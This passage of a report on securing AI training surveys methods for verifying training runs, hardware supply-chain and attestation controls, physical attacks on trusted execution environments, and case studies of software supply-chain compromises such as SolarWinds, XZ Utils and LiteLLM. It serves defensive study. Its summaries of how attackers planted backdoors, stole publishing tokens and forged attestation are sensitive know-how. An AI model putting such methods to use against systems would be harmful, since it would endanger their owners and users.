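| Method | What it checks | Extra computation | Largest model tested | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
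| Proof-of-learning (2021) | Selected stretches of training, within a tolerance | Re-running those stretches | ResNet-50, 23 million parameters | That no false log fits the tolerance, which later work disproved |
| Controlled rounding (2024) | The whole run, exactly | Higher-precision arithmetic and a full repeat | GPT-2, 117 million | An auditor who can repeat the training |
| OPEN-1B (2026) | Any step, exactly | About 5 times the cost of ordinary training, plus digests and replays | 1.61 billion | Gensyn's library, and enough volunteers |
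| CertiSum (2026) | Nothing by itself, but allows exact replay on different chips | 12–77% per step, plus replays | 8 billion for matching weights; 14 billion for speed | An auditor with access to the weights and data |
| Training Witnesses (2026) | A random 1% of steps | Up to 19% more training time | 2 billion | A disguised program on the trainer's machine |
| ReplayAudit (2026) | A sample of fine-tuning steps | Replaying the sample | 7 billion for an audit; 14 billion for replay | An auditor with access to the weights and data |
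| Kaizen (2024) | Every training step | About 15 minutes per step | VGG-11 | The cryptography |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | A score of the finished model | 131 seconds for the main calculations | 13 billion | The cryptography; the proof doesn't cover training |

None of these methods would reject a run because its declared data was poisoned.

### The gap to frontier training runs

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10^21 operations. The EU's threshold for models with systemic risk, 10^25, is about 2,600 times higher. The experiments with larger models covered only short runs, adapters or a finished model's scores.

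Overheads that are tolerable for a small model also become expensive for a large one. Gensyn's method would raise the cost of a $100 million run to more than $500 million. CertiSum would add $12 million to $61 million if its range of overheads for large inputs held at that size. Hourly checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, at 14 terabytes each, would fill about 30 petabytes in three months. An auditor would normally need dozens of GPUs just to hold one of these checkpoints in memory, and would have to protect the weights as carefully as the developer does.

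Exact repetition may already be practical at this scale for developers themselves. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the software that trained DeepSeek-V4 as deterministic from end to end. A developer with such software could replay random steps on a second cluster with separate administrators. If Megatron Core's 2 per cent overhead held for a $100 million run, and the developer replayed 1 per cent of the steps, the extra computing would cost about $3 million. This could expose an insider who tampered with many steps on the first cluster, but outsiders would still have to trust the developer, which controls both clusters.

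## Buying hardware and checking it before use

A developer that replays its training on a second cluster still depends on the companies that made both clusters. If one supplier delivered altered network cards to both sites, separate administrators would not help. Digests and signatures don't solve this, because altered firmware can make a check appear to succeed.

The main general guide to buying trustworthy equipment is NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), often called SP 800-161. NIST wrote it mainly for US federal agencies. Thiergart and colleagues tell AI developers to follow it for most hardware and add stricter rules for accelerators.

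Suppose a developer orders 1,250 servers, each with eight accelerators, two ordinary processors, several network cards, local drives and a management controller. The management controller is a small separate computer that lets administrators remotely restart the server, repair it and reinstall its software, even when its main processors are off.

### Ranking the components

Nobody can examine every part of 1,250 servers closely. NIST therefore recommends starting with a criticality analysis, which works out which parts would do the most damage if they failed or if someone tampered with them. Critical parts should at least get tamper protection, inspection and scanning for counterfeits. For this order, the ranking might look like this:

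| Component | What an attacker could do through it | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Read the weights while the chip is using them | Highest |
| Management controller | Replace firmware, or disable the server remotely | Highest |
| Main processors and boot firmware | Control everything that loads afterwards | Highest |
| Network card | Copy or alter unencrypted data as it passes | High |
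| Local drive | Recover checkpoints after the developer discards it | High |
| Power supply | Mostly cause outages | Lower |

A component's price is a poor guide to which components to check first. The management controller is one of the cheaper chips in a server, but malicious code in it can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.

NIST also recommends keeping an inventory of direct suppliers that records each contract, what the supplier provides, which projects use it and how critical those projects are. If a supplier announces a break-in to its factory network, the developer can use the inventory to find the affected machines quickly.

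### Choosing manufacturers and sellers

Buyers can keep lists of vetted manufacturers and bidders. For spare parts, NIST prefers the original manufacturer, then an authorised distributor, then an authorised reseller. The buyer should confirm the authorisation, since a seller can falsely claim to have it. If only an unauthorised seller has the part, the buyer should check whether that seller has a history of counterfeits or a criminal record. NIST also suggests keeping a stock of critical spares, so that buyers are not tempted to choose a seller only because it can deliver quickly.

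Buyers who don't check their hardware may end up using counterfeits. In May 2024, the US Department of Justice announced that Onur Aksoy had been sentenced to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment. He ran at least 19 companies and about 25 storefronts on Amazon and eBay, which took in more than $100 million. His suppliers in China and Hong Kong altered older, cheaper Cisco devices, some of them discarded, to look like new and more expensive models. US customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but other devices reached hospitals, schools and the US military.

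The motive in that case was money, and many of the devices worked badly. But a counterfeit can also weaken security. In *The Fake Cisco* (2020), the security company F-Secure took apart two counterfeit switches that a customer found only because a software update stopped them working. Their makers had bypassed the checks that should have prevented the switches' software from running on unofficial hardware. F-Secure found no backdoor, but anyone who can bypass those checks for profit could also bypass them to install a backdoor.

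### Passing requirements down the chain

The company that sells the servers probably didn't make most of their parts. NIST recommends that contracts require the main supplier to impose the same security rules on its subcontractors. It also recommends that buyers look into their suppliers' suppliers, sometimes to the fourth or fifth company in the chain. Buyers and suppliers should also agree on who must tell whom about a security problem. These promises get harder to check further down the chain, because the buyer has a contract only with the main supplier.

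Thiergart and colleagues would have contracts for accelerators name specific security features:

- a root of trust with an identity built in at the factory;
- memory that the server's main processor cannot read, with the accelerator itself controlling the restriction;
- encryption of data travelling between accelerators;
- checks that the accelerator starts correctly and runs only authorised code;
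- device attestation;
- protection against physical tampering.

Designers have to include these features before they send a chip's design to the factory, so a buyer needs to ask for them years before delivery. A laboratory that spends billions of dollars on chips might be able to influence a manufacturer's plans, but a smaller one can only choose among features already on sale.

### Protecting goods in transit

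Attackers can tamper with hardware between the factory and the buyer. An internal US National Security Agency document, published by the journalist Glenn Greenwald in 2014, described staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installing surveillance implants and sending it on. Its photographs showed people opening a Cisco box.

NIST's guide recommends several measures against interception. Location tags can reveal a diverted or delayed crate. Varying delivery companies, routes and times makes an interception harder to plan. Shipping to a central depot and sending the paperwork separately both hide which site will use the equipment. Cisco's security chief said in 2015 that, for this reason, the company sometimes shipped equipment to addresses with no connection to the real customer.

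These measures work better for a few network encryptors than for 1,250 AI servers. Few organisations buy that many servers, and it is hard to hide the destination of a shipment that fills dozens of lorries. The developer therefore also needs to check the servers when they arrive.

### Inspecting and enrolling a new server

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022), in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, built a working example of such checks with Dell, HP, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Intel, Seagate and others. This NIST guide, SP 1800-34, relies on a platform certificate, a list of a machine's parts that the manufacturer signs at the factory. The certificate also identifies the machine's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with its own secret key, so nobody can use the certificate for a different machine. An administrator then:

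1. connects the new machine to a quarantined network;
2. obtains its platform certificate, from the machine itself or the manufacturer's website;
3. verifies the manufacturer's signature and confirms that the certificate belongs to this machine's TPM;
4. scans the machine and compares its parts and serial numbers with the certificate;
5. scans the firmware for unexpected or outdated versions;
6. adds the machine to the asset inventory under a permanent identifier.

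The check continues after the machine enters service. If an engineer replaces a memory module, the parts no longer match, so the owner signs an additional certificate that records the change. An unexplained mismatch raises an alert.

A serial number isn't very strong evidence that a part is genuine, because a counterfeit could report a genuine part's number. Each Seagate drive in the project gave stronger evidence by using a secret key it held to sign a fresh challenge from the server. A drive with only a copied serial number could not do this. Each drive also signed the digests of its own firmware.

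In one set of tests, Diamond and colleagues gave the software another machine's records, and in another they changed the parts of a virtual machine. The software detected each mismatch. But they say their evaluation was not comprehensive and did not simulate an attack, and they did not test the software against a part built to imitate a genuine one. Some of the tools were prototypes, and the equipment did not include AI accelerators. A scan also lists only parts that identify themselves, so it could miss an extra chip soldered to the motherboard.

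For accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues add tests of whether the promised features work. On a sample of the chips, the developer would request a signed report, then try to read protected memory from the main processor and to load unsigned firmware, both of which should fail. The draft also requires physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-rays and electrical testing.

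### How a server reports what it has loaded

A server can pass inspection on Monday and start with altered firmware on Tuesday. To catch this, the developer can use measured boot, in which each program computes the digest of the next one before starting it. The TPM keeps a running record in a register, R, that software can add to but not set freely. With H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two values end to end:

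- R₀ = 0
- R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ H(boot firmware))
- R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ H(operating-system loader))
- R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ H(operating system))

If an attacker alters the loader, R₂ is already wrong when the attacker's code begins to run, because the boot firmware measures the loader before starting it. That code can add more values to the register, but finding one that restores the expected result would take an impractical number of guesses.

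Nothing measures the first piece of code in the chain. It is part of the root of trust, and manufacturers usually put it in memory that nobody can rewrite. If that code is malicious or flawed, all later measurements could be false.

Measured boot only records which programs loaded. A related method, secure boot, stops the machine if a program lacks a valid signature. The counterfeiters in F-Secure's investigation had bypassed this kind of signature check.

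One server in the example order would need several signed reports, because the management controller and accelerators run firmware that the main processor's TPM doesn't measure by itself:

| Part of the server | What its report covers | Source of the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller, with its own security chip | The controller's firmware | Server manufacturer |
| Main processors, with the TPM | Boot firmware, loader and operating system | Manufacturer for the firmware; the developer's own build system for the rest |
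| Each of the eight accelerators | Its firmware and security settings | Accelerator manufacturer |
| Network cards and drives | Their firmware, if they support attestation | Device manufacturers, if they publish them |

Before the key service releases keys to an approved job, it can check the machine as follows:

1. It sends the server a new random number, so that the server can't reuse an old report.
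2. Each device includes the number in its report and signs the report with its own key.
3. The service verifies each device's certificate and confirms that the device is in the asset inventory and that the manufacturer hasn't revoked its certificate.
4. It compares the reported digests with the reference values.
5. If everything matches, it encrypts the data key so that only the checked environment can open it.

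Checking the inventory matters as much as checking the certificate. The certificate proves that the manufacturer made the accelerator, but an attacker can buy a genuine one too. By checking the inventory, the service can refuse any accelerator the developer never bought.

Reference values are often the weak point. For the Seagate drives, the project team received the expected digests directly from the company. A developer without published values for a network card can record its firmware digest on arrival and watch for changes, but this does not detect tampering that happened before delivery.

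### Controlling firmware updates

Any firmware update changes the digest, so a server will fail its next check unless the developer has already added the new digest to the reference values. Before adding it, the developer can verify the manufacturer's signature and test the update on a few servers. Once every server has the update, the developer removes the old digest, because an attacker could otherwise reinstall a version with a known flaw and still receive keys.

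A flaw in management controllers shows why speed matters. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC, AMI's management software, which many server manufacturers use. An attacker who could reach the controller over the network could bypass its login and take over the server. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. It affected models including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA GPUs. In June 2025, CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first management controller flaw on the list. CISA didn't say who had exploited it or how often.

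Device attestation would not have revealed this flaw in advance, because the vulnerable firmware was genuine. The manufacturer had signed it, and its digest matched the reference value. A developer could have reduced the risk by putting management controllers on a separate network that few people and programs can reach.

An infected controller may also falsely report that an update succeeded. In December 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that hid in the management controllers of HP servers. It blocked firmware updates while simulating their installation, so an administrator who relied on the version number the controller reported would have thought the update had worked. A separate security chip that measures the firmware directly could detect this.

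### Repairs and disposal

Large clusters need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, it reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. At the same rate, the example order of 10,000 accelerators would have about 90 interruptions from faulty GPUs in that time. If half of those required a replacement, technicians would replace an accelerator almost every day. They must inspect and enrol each new part, and a developer that skips these steps to restart a run sooner gives an attacker an easy way into the cluster.

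Parts sent out for repair can also come back altered. NIST advises removing the organisation's data before a part leaves and running diagnostics before it returns to service. It also recommends tracking failure rates, mainly to plan replacements. An unusual run of failures might help engineers find a batch of counterfeits too.

An accelerator's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but local drives can keep checkpoints and training data for years. Deleting the files doesn't erase their contents, and even overwriting a solid-state drive can leave data behind, because the drive has spare storage that ordinary commands don't reach. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* therefore distinguish between clearing a drive, which prevents recovery with simple tools; purging it, which should prevent recovery even in a laboratory; and destroying it.

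In 2022, Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business paid a $35 million penalty over careless disposal of computer equipment. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it had hired a moving company with no experience in destroying data to remove thousands of drives and servers. Some turned up on an internet auction site with customers' data still on them. In a separate programme to replace equipment, the business couldn't find 42 servers.

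A model developer can reduce this risk by encrypting every drive from its first day in use and destroying the key when the drive is retired, as it would for a checkpoint. If a drive held the most sensitive weights, the developer could also shred it on site and record its serial number in the inventory.

### Could an inspection find an altered chip?

The checks described so far rely on the chips matching their designs. Someone at a factory could add or change a few circuits, creating a hardware Trojan. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a change could bypass all the other protections.

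In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) tested how well inspectors could find such changes, using four chips with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, and the other photographed the chips with an electron microscope and used software to find where the images and designs differed. Altering the files avoided the need to manufacture special chips, and the comparison works the same way whether the chip or the file is altered.

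The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three in the 28-nanometre chip and none in the three older types. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells, few enough for people to check by hand.

These results are encouraging for a company that designs a chip and wants to check its factory's work, but they help an AI developer much less. The developer doesn't have the design files for the accelerators it buys, and a modern accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, made with a much finer process than any in the study. The method also can't detect a backdoor that was already in the design.

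Preparing a chip for this kind of imaging destroys it, so a buyer could examine only a sample. If an attacker had altered 1 per cent of the 10,000 accelerators, a sample of 30 would have a 26 per cent chance of including an altered one. A 90 per cent chance would require a sample of about 229, and destroying that many would cost nearly $7 million at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If the attacker had altered just one accelerator, even a sample of 229 would have only a 2.3 per cent chance of including it.

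Some changes are also hard to see. In 2013, researchers described a Trojan that altered only the doping (the impurities that control how transistors conduct) of a few transistors and left the wiring unchanged. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how vulnerable the ready-made building blocks of chips are to such tampering.

### The disputed report of implanted server chips

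The best-known claim of a hardware attack remains unconfirmed. In October 2018, *The Big Hack*, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley in *Bloomberg Businessweek*, reported that Chinese military operatives had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to server motherboards from Supermicro, a US company. According to the article, the chips gave attackers access through the management controller and reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Robertson and Riley cited 17 anonymous sources for the hardware manipulation and other parts of the story.

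Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the denials. Supermicro hired an investigations firm, which reported finding no malicious hardware when it tested current motherboards and older models of the kinds sold to Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg stood by the article and published a longer one in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

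Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. This is strong evidence against the report as published, because so many boards were supposedly affected and so many researchers were eager to find one. A smaller operation is still possible, since the companies or governments involved might keep it secret, and the investigators could test only the boards they had.

An attack of this kind is technically possible. Later in 2018, the security researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small device that changed a Supermicro management controller's firmware as the controller read it from memory. It is sensible for buyers to prepare for implants without treating the 2018 report as evidence of how common they are. Attackers may also have an easier route, since exploiting the 2025 management-controller bug required no access to a factory.

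### What confidential computing costs

Confidential computing means running programs in a trusted execution environment. It gives a developer some protection even if an attacker controls the server's operating system.

Confidential computing slows NVIDIA's H100 GPUs only slightly when they run language models to answer users' questions. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with the protection on and off. The loss of speed was below 7 per cent for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found 4 to 8 per cent lower throughput, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more work at once. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data moving to and from the GPU, so a job that does a lot of calculation on little data is hardly affected.

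Protection can slow training far more when several GPUs are used, because they have to exchange results at every step. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that with four protected GPUs, each training step took eight times as long on average, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. That slowdown would be unacceptable for a large run. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips have hardware that encrypts the direct links between GPUs, and NVIDIA claims almost the same throughput with the protection on. That claim matters more for frontier training than the H100 results do, but it comes from the company selling the chips.

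### Physical attacks on protected memory

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. In each, they placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and its memory:

| Attack | Type of memory | Protections affected | Reported cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
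| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but to keep memory fast, they produce the same encrypted result whenever they write the same data to the same place. They also can't always detect when someone has put old encrypted data back. The attackers exploited these weaknesses to read secrets or change what a protected program did.

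WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered the keys that processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key could forge a report stating that an unprotected machine was secure. TEE.fail showed that this could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU protection without an attack on the GPU itself. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation and code verification on Blackwell chips rely on a trusted execution environment in the main processor.

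Intel and AMD replied that their protections are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind. NVIDIA said that physical security, together with the processor's own protections, reduces the risk to its GPUs. These replies are consistent with the companies' earlier statements, and the attacks do require someone to open the server. But people often buy confidential computing because they don't trust the data centre's operator, whose technicians can open the server.

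The Security Level 5 draft concludes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, although a state attacker might well bribe a technician. Its rules would require chips that detect tampering and possibly erase their secrets in response, and would forbid anyone to be alone with the servers. A developer also gets some protection from stolen attestation keys if it accepts attestation reports only from enrolled machines. An attacker would then have to take the key from one of the developer's own servers instead of from one bought second-hand.

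Much of this protection currently has to come from guards and locked rooms, though better hardware may eventually help. IFP published a proposal for accelerators with a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor that could prove how someone had used the chip. Opening the enclosure would erase the secrets inside and disable the chip. The proposal estimates that a prototype would take three years and about $30 million, and argues that chip companies are unlikely to build one in time without public support.

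### What a cloud customer can demand

A developer that rents its servers can't choose the reseller or X-ray the motherboards. The supply-chain guidance from Australia, the US and their partners suggests contract terms for such customers. As TechInformed, a trade publication, reports, these include the right to audit the provider, separate cloud locations for the customer's systems, limits on using customers' data for training, plans for keeping the service running, and a clear division of responsibility for security. A developer could add terms that correspond to the steps a buyer would take:

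| Step for a buyer | What a cloud customer can ask for |
|---|---|
| Choosing suppliers | The names of the server and accelerator manufacturers, and the rules that apply to their subcontractors |
| Inspecting and enrolling servers | Audit reports, and a list of the device identities reserved for the customer |
| Checking firmware at start-up | Signed reports that the customer can verify with its own software |
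| Controlling updates | Notice of firmware changes, with new reference values in advance |
| Destroying drives | Encryption under keys that the customer controls, and proof of destruction |

Signed reports are especially useful because the customer can check them automatically each time a server starts, whereas an audit might happen once a year. For this to work, the customer has to run the key service somewhere the provider can't control, because otherwise the provider could release the keys without any check.

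Even then, the customer relies on the provider for physical security. Large customers may be able to negotiate dedicated rooms, their own guards or cameras they can watch themselves. Small customers will probably have to accept the provider's standard contract.

### Dependence on a few companies

NIST recommends buying critical products from several suppliers so that one compromised supplier can't affect everything. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to encrypted links between sites by requiring two encryptors in series from different manufacturers, so an attacker would need a flaw in both.

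A developer can't protect its accelerators in the same way. Data has to be unencrypted while a chip calculates with it, so a backdoor in that chip exposes the weights whatever the other chips do. If a developer used two brands, either manufacturer could leak the model. The draft calls for other safeguards if the market doesn't allow diverse suppliers.

Buying chips from a second manufacturer is more useful against sabotage than against theft. In the CertiSum experiment, AMD and NVIDIA chips produced identical weights, so a developer could repeat some training steps on the other manufacturer's chips and compare the results. This might expose a chip made to miscalculate, but it would not detect one that copies the weights.

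There are also few suppliers further up the supply chain. AMD and NVIDIA both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, for their leading accelerators, and three companies make nearly all of the high-speed memory these accelerators use. The draft mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip factories, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

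Some of the most important designs are becoming easier to inspect. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA have developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that manufacturers can build into processors and accelerators. Outsiders can look for flaws in the published design, but they would still need to trust the factory to follow it.

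## What real compromises show about these controls

Attackers can usually get malicious code into other people's software without altering a chip. In five well-documented cases between 2019 and 2026, they did so through a build server, a volunteer project, a package name, an automated release process and a security scanner. The last three cases involved packages that AI developers use.

### SolarWinds: code added during the build

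SolarWinds sells Orion, a network monitoring program. Attackers added a backdoor to versions released between March and June 2020. They had tested whether they could add code to an Orion build in October 2019, and SolarWinds found that they had been in its systems for at least nine months before that test. The company never established exactly how they got in, but it considers the most likely routes to be an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or a trick such as a phishing email.

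According to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a malicious program on the build server waited for SolarWinds' Orion software to compile, replaced one source file with an altered copy, then restored the original. The source repository never changed. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that several backdoored updates carried SolarWinds' digital signature. SANS, a security training organisation, did not think anyone had stolen the certificate, so SolarWinds probably signed the updates in the normal way. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them.

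FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in to its own network. The first clue did not involve Orion. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that an alert flagged a second phone registered to receive login codes for an employee's account, and that the employee had not registered it. More than 100 staff worked on the case, and they analysed Orion's code only after exhausting nearly every other lead. The Record reports that they examined 4,000 executable files and decompiled millions of lines of code. Few AI developers could investigate every product they buy this thoroughly.

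Code review would have missed the attack, because the repository contained no malicious code. Customers who checked the signature would have accepted the update, and those who pinned digests would have added the malicious update's digest to their lists. A short trial on a test machine would probably have found nothing, because the backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation.

An isolated build service that starts each build in a fresh environment would have made it harder to keep a malicious program on the build server. But attackers this patient might have taken over the service itself. An independent rebuild is the control most likely to have exposed the change, because a clean machine would have compiled the original source file. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments, with separate credentials, and compares the results.

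Customers whose Orion servers had no internet access were safe even with the backdoor installed, since it couldn't contact the attackers. This is a good reason to restrict outgoing connections from machines that hold model weights, whatever checks their software has passed.

### XZ Utils: a trusted maintainer

XZ Utils is a free compression tool, and some Linux systems load part of its code into the program that handles remote logins. An attacker using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch in October 2021. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and urged the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over control. Collin replied that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Jia Tan could add code directly to the repository by the end of 2022 and published a release in March 2023. A co-maintainer's changes did not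 need anyone else's approval, according to The Intercept (2024).

Jia Tan added the backdoor in February 2024, in two parts. Most of it went into the repository disguised as test files for the compression code. These files are binary, so reviewers can't read them like source code. The script that activated the backdoor was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Linux distributions download. Jia Tan created and signed that archive. Collin, who publishes as Larhzu, says the test files are harmless without the script.

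The discovery was partly luck. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that remote logins on a Debian system were using a lot of processor time. In one test, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. A memory-checking tool also reported errors. Freund, who says he isn't a security researcher, published his findings on 29 March, 34 days after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions. Debian still halted its builds to reinstall its build machines, apparently in case the malicious code had spread to them.

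A signature check would have accepted the archive because Jia Tan was one of the project's legitimate signers. A second reviewer of changes to the repository might have questioned the test files, but could not have caught the script, which was only in the archive. A hosted platform that built each release directly from the repository would have left the script out. Arch Linux switched to building from the repository on 28 March. If releases had to be built this way, Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository too, but other people would then have had a better chance of noticing it.

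Reproducible builds don't detect a backdoor that is already in the files they start from. A distribution that built XZ twice from the same release archive could have got the same backdoor both times. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the malicious script, but release archives often contain extra generated files, so one more would not have looked suspicious. The backdoor also activated only in package builds for Linux distributions, which Freund thinks was probably meant to hinder investigators.

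### PyTorch: a package with the same name

PyTorch publishes stable releases, along with "nightly" builds for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, the Linux nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch hosted on its own package index. An attacker uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, which did not require breaking into any system. The installation tool, pip, gave priority to the PyPI version, so people who used pip to install one of these nightly builds between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package.

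According to PyTorch, the impostor included a program that collected environment variables, SSH keys (which give access to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. The program ran only if the user's code imported the package, which PyTorch doesn't do by default. It took only files smaller than 99,999 bytes, which would have excluded a model checkpoint but not the SSH key to the server that stores it. Wiz (2022) reports that the package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data, but the people whose keys the program collected can't check this.

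PyTorch learned of the problem on 30 December but doesn't say who noticed it. It renamed the dependency and registered a harmless placeholder on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

A lock file containing the genuine package's digest would have blocked the fake package. But people who use nightly builds want new files every day, so they are less likely to use a lock file. Checking that the package came from PyTorch's repository would also have worked, although PyPI did not support attestations until 2024. Reviewing PyTorch's code would have revealed nothing, because the attacker hadn't changed it.

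A deployment check might have missed the impostor too. If a company's build system had downloaded the impostor while building a training image, the image would still have had valid provenance. But the part that stole data was a separate program, not a Python script, so an allowlisting tool that blocks unknown programs could have stopped it.

A closed laboratory faces the same risk with its internal packages. An outsider who learns the name of one, perhaps from an error message or a job advertisement, could register that name on PyPI. The laboratory can prevent its installers from downloading the outsider's package by making them use only an internal index.

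### Ultralytics: two attacks in four days

The attackers who used Ultralytics to mine cryptocurrency in December 2024 got in by two routes. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that they first compromised the project's automated workflow on GitHub and tampered with a cache it used during builds. The workflow then published the malicious releases as if they were normal ones. The attackers uploaded the second round of releases directly, using an old PyPI token. Ultralytics had since moved to trusted publishing, so it may no longer have needed the token, but nobody had revoked it.

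Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that the first malicious release was available for about 12 hours and one from the second round for about eight. Plushcap's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack*, a summary of Snyk's account, credits the discovery to automated abuse detection in Google Colab, a service for running Python code online. Users also noticed that their processors were unusually busy. Mining is hard to hide because it uses so much computing power, whereas malware that only copied a few keys might have gone unnoticed for longer.

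Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing", according to Socket, a software security company. William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestation system, replied that the malicious packages had valid attestations. Woodruff was right about the first round. Those attestations accurately named Ultralytics' workflow, so investigators could concentrate on the repository and the build instead of looking for a stolen token.

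The second round of Ultralytics releases had no attestations and matched no activity in the repository. An installer that expected attestations from Ultralytics would have rejected them, but judging by PyPI's account, tools had not yet adopted such checks.

Isolating builds from shared caches, as SLSA Build Level 3 requires, would have stopped the first round but not the second. Rebuilding the package from its stated commit would have exposed the first round. The second round had no matching commit to rebuild, which would have been a warning. After the first round, Ultralytics could have prevented the second by revoking every credential the workflow could read. PyPI now advises any compromised project to do this.

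### LiteLLM: a token stolen through a security tool

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets programs use many companies' AI models through one interface. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces LiteLLM's compromise to Trivy, a tool that scans software for known vulnerabilities. The LiteLLM project ran Trivy in its automated pipeline as a security measure. Attackers who had compromised Trivy used it to obtain the project's PyPI token.

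On 24 March 2026, the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions to PyPI without touching the project's repository. The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens. PyPI explains that attackers use such credentials to compromise more packages and then steal credentials from those packages' users. The Trivy compromise also led to malicious releases of another package, telnyx.

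People noticed the LiteLLM attack because the malware had a bug. According to Trend Micro, the malware started endless copies of itself and crashed the machines it was on. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Anthropic's Claude to help confirm that the package was malicious. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload and made the package unavailable a little over an hour later. By then, users had downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times.

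LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) states that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI gives a total of 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and has the records. LiteLLM warned that anyone who had installed or upgraded the package during a window of more than five hours might be affected.

Pinning dependencies to exact versions made a large difference. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and fetched the latest version. Users with a lock file kept the version they already had. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected, because its dependencies were pinned.

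A provenance check would have rejected the malicious versions if LiteLLM had been publishing attestations, but the project adopted trusted publishing only after the attack. Trusted publishing would also have removed the need for a long-lived token. Code review could not have helped, because the attackers never submitted their changes to the repository. LiteLLM might have prevented the theft of its publishing token by running the scanner in an environment without access to it. Its new release pipeline uses isolated environments and separates releases more clearly.

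LiteLLM also had to find out whether the attackers had altered earlier versions. It computed digests for 20 earlier PyPI releases and 20 container images, searched them for signs of the malware and compared their contents with the matching commits. It found no tampering. LiteLLM says a firm called Veria Labs independently reviewed the last 20 versions. A developer can compare releases with their commits only if it has kept a reliable record of which commit produced each release.

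### How long the malicious code went unnoticed

| Case | Time from first malicious release to disclosure or removal | First known clue |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | About nine months | An unexpected phone registration at a customer |
| XZ Utils | 34 days | Slow logins and memory errors |
| PyTorch nightly | Up to five days | Not published |
| Ultralytics | About 12 hours for the first release | Signs of cryptocurrency mining |
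| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Crashing machines |

In the compromises where the first clue is known, it came from people noticing odd behaviour, not from checking a digest, a signature or provenance. People used these tools afterwards to find out what had happened.

PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes an installer ignore packages published within a recent period, such as the last three days. This would have protected users from the malicious releases of LiteLLM and telnyx, and from the Ultralytics release that was available for 12 hours. It would have covered only part of the PyTorch attack and done nothing about SolarWinds or XZ. A cooldown also delays security fixes, so PyPI suggests combining it with a vulnerability scanner and making exceptions for urgent updates. It works only if somebody else installs the package first and notices the problem.

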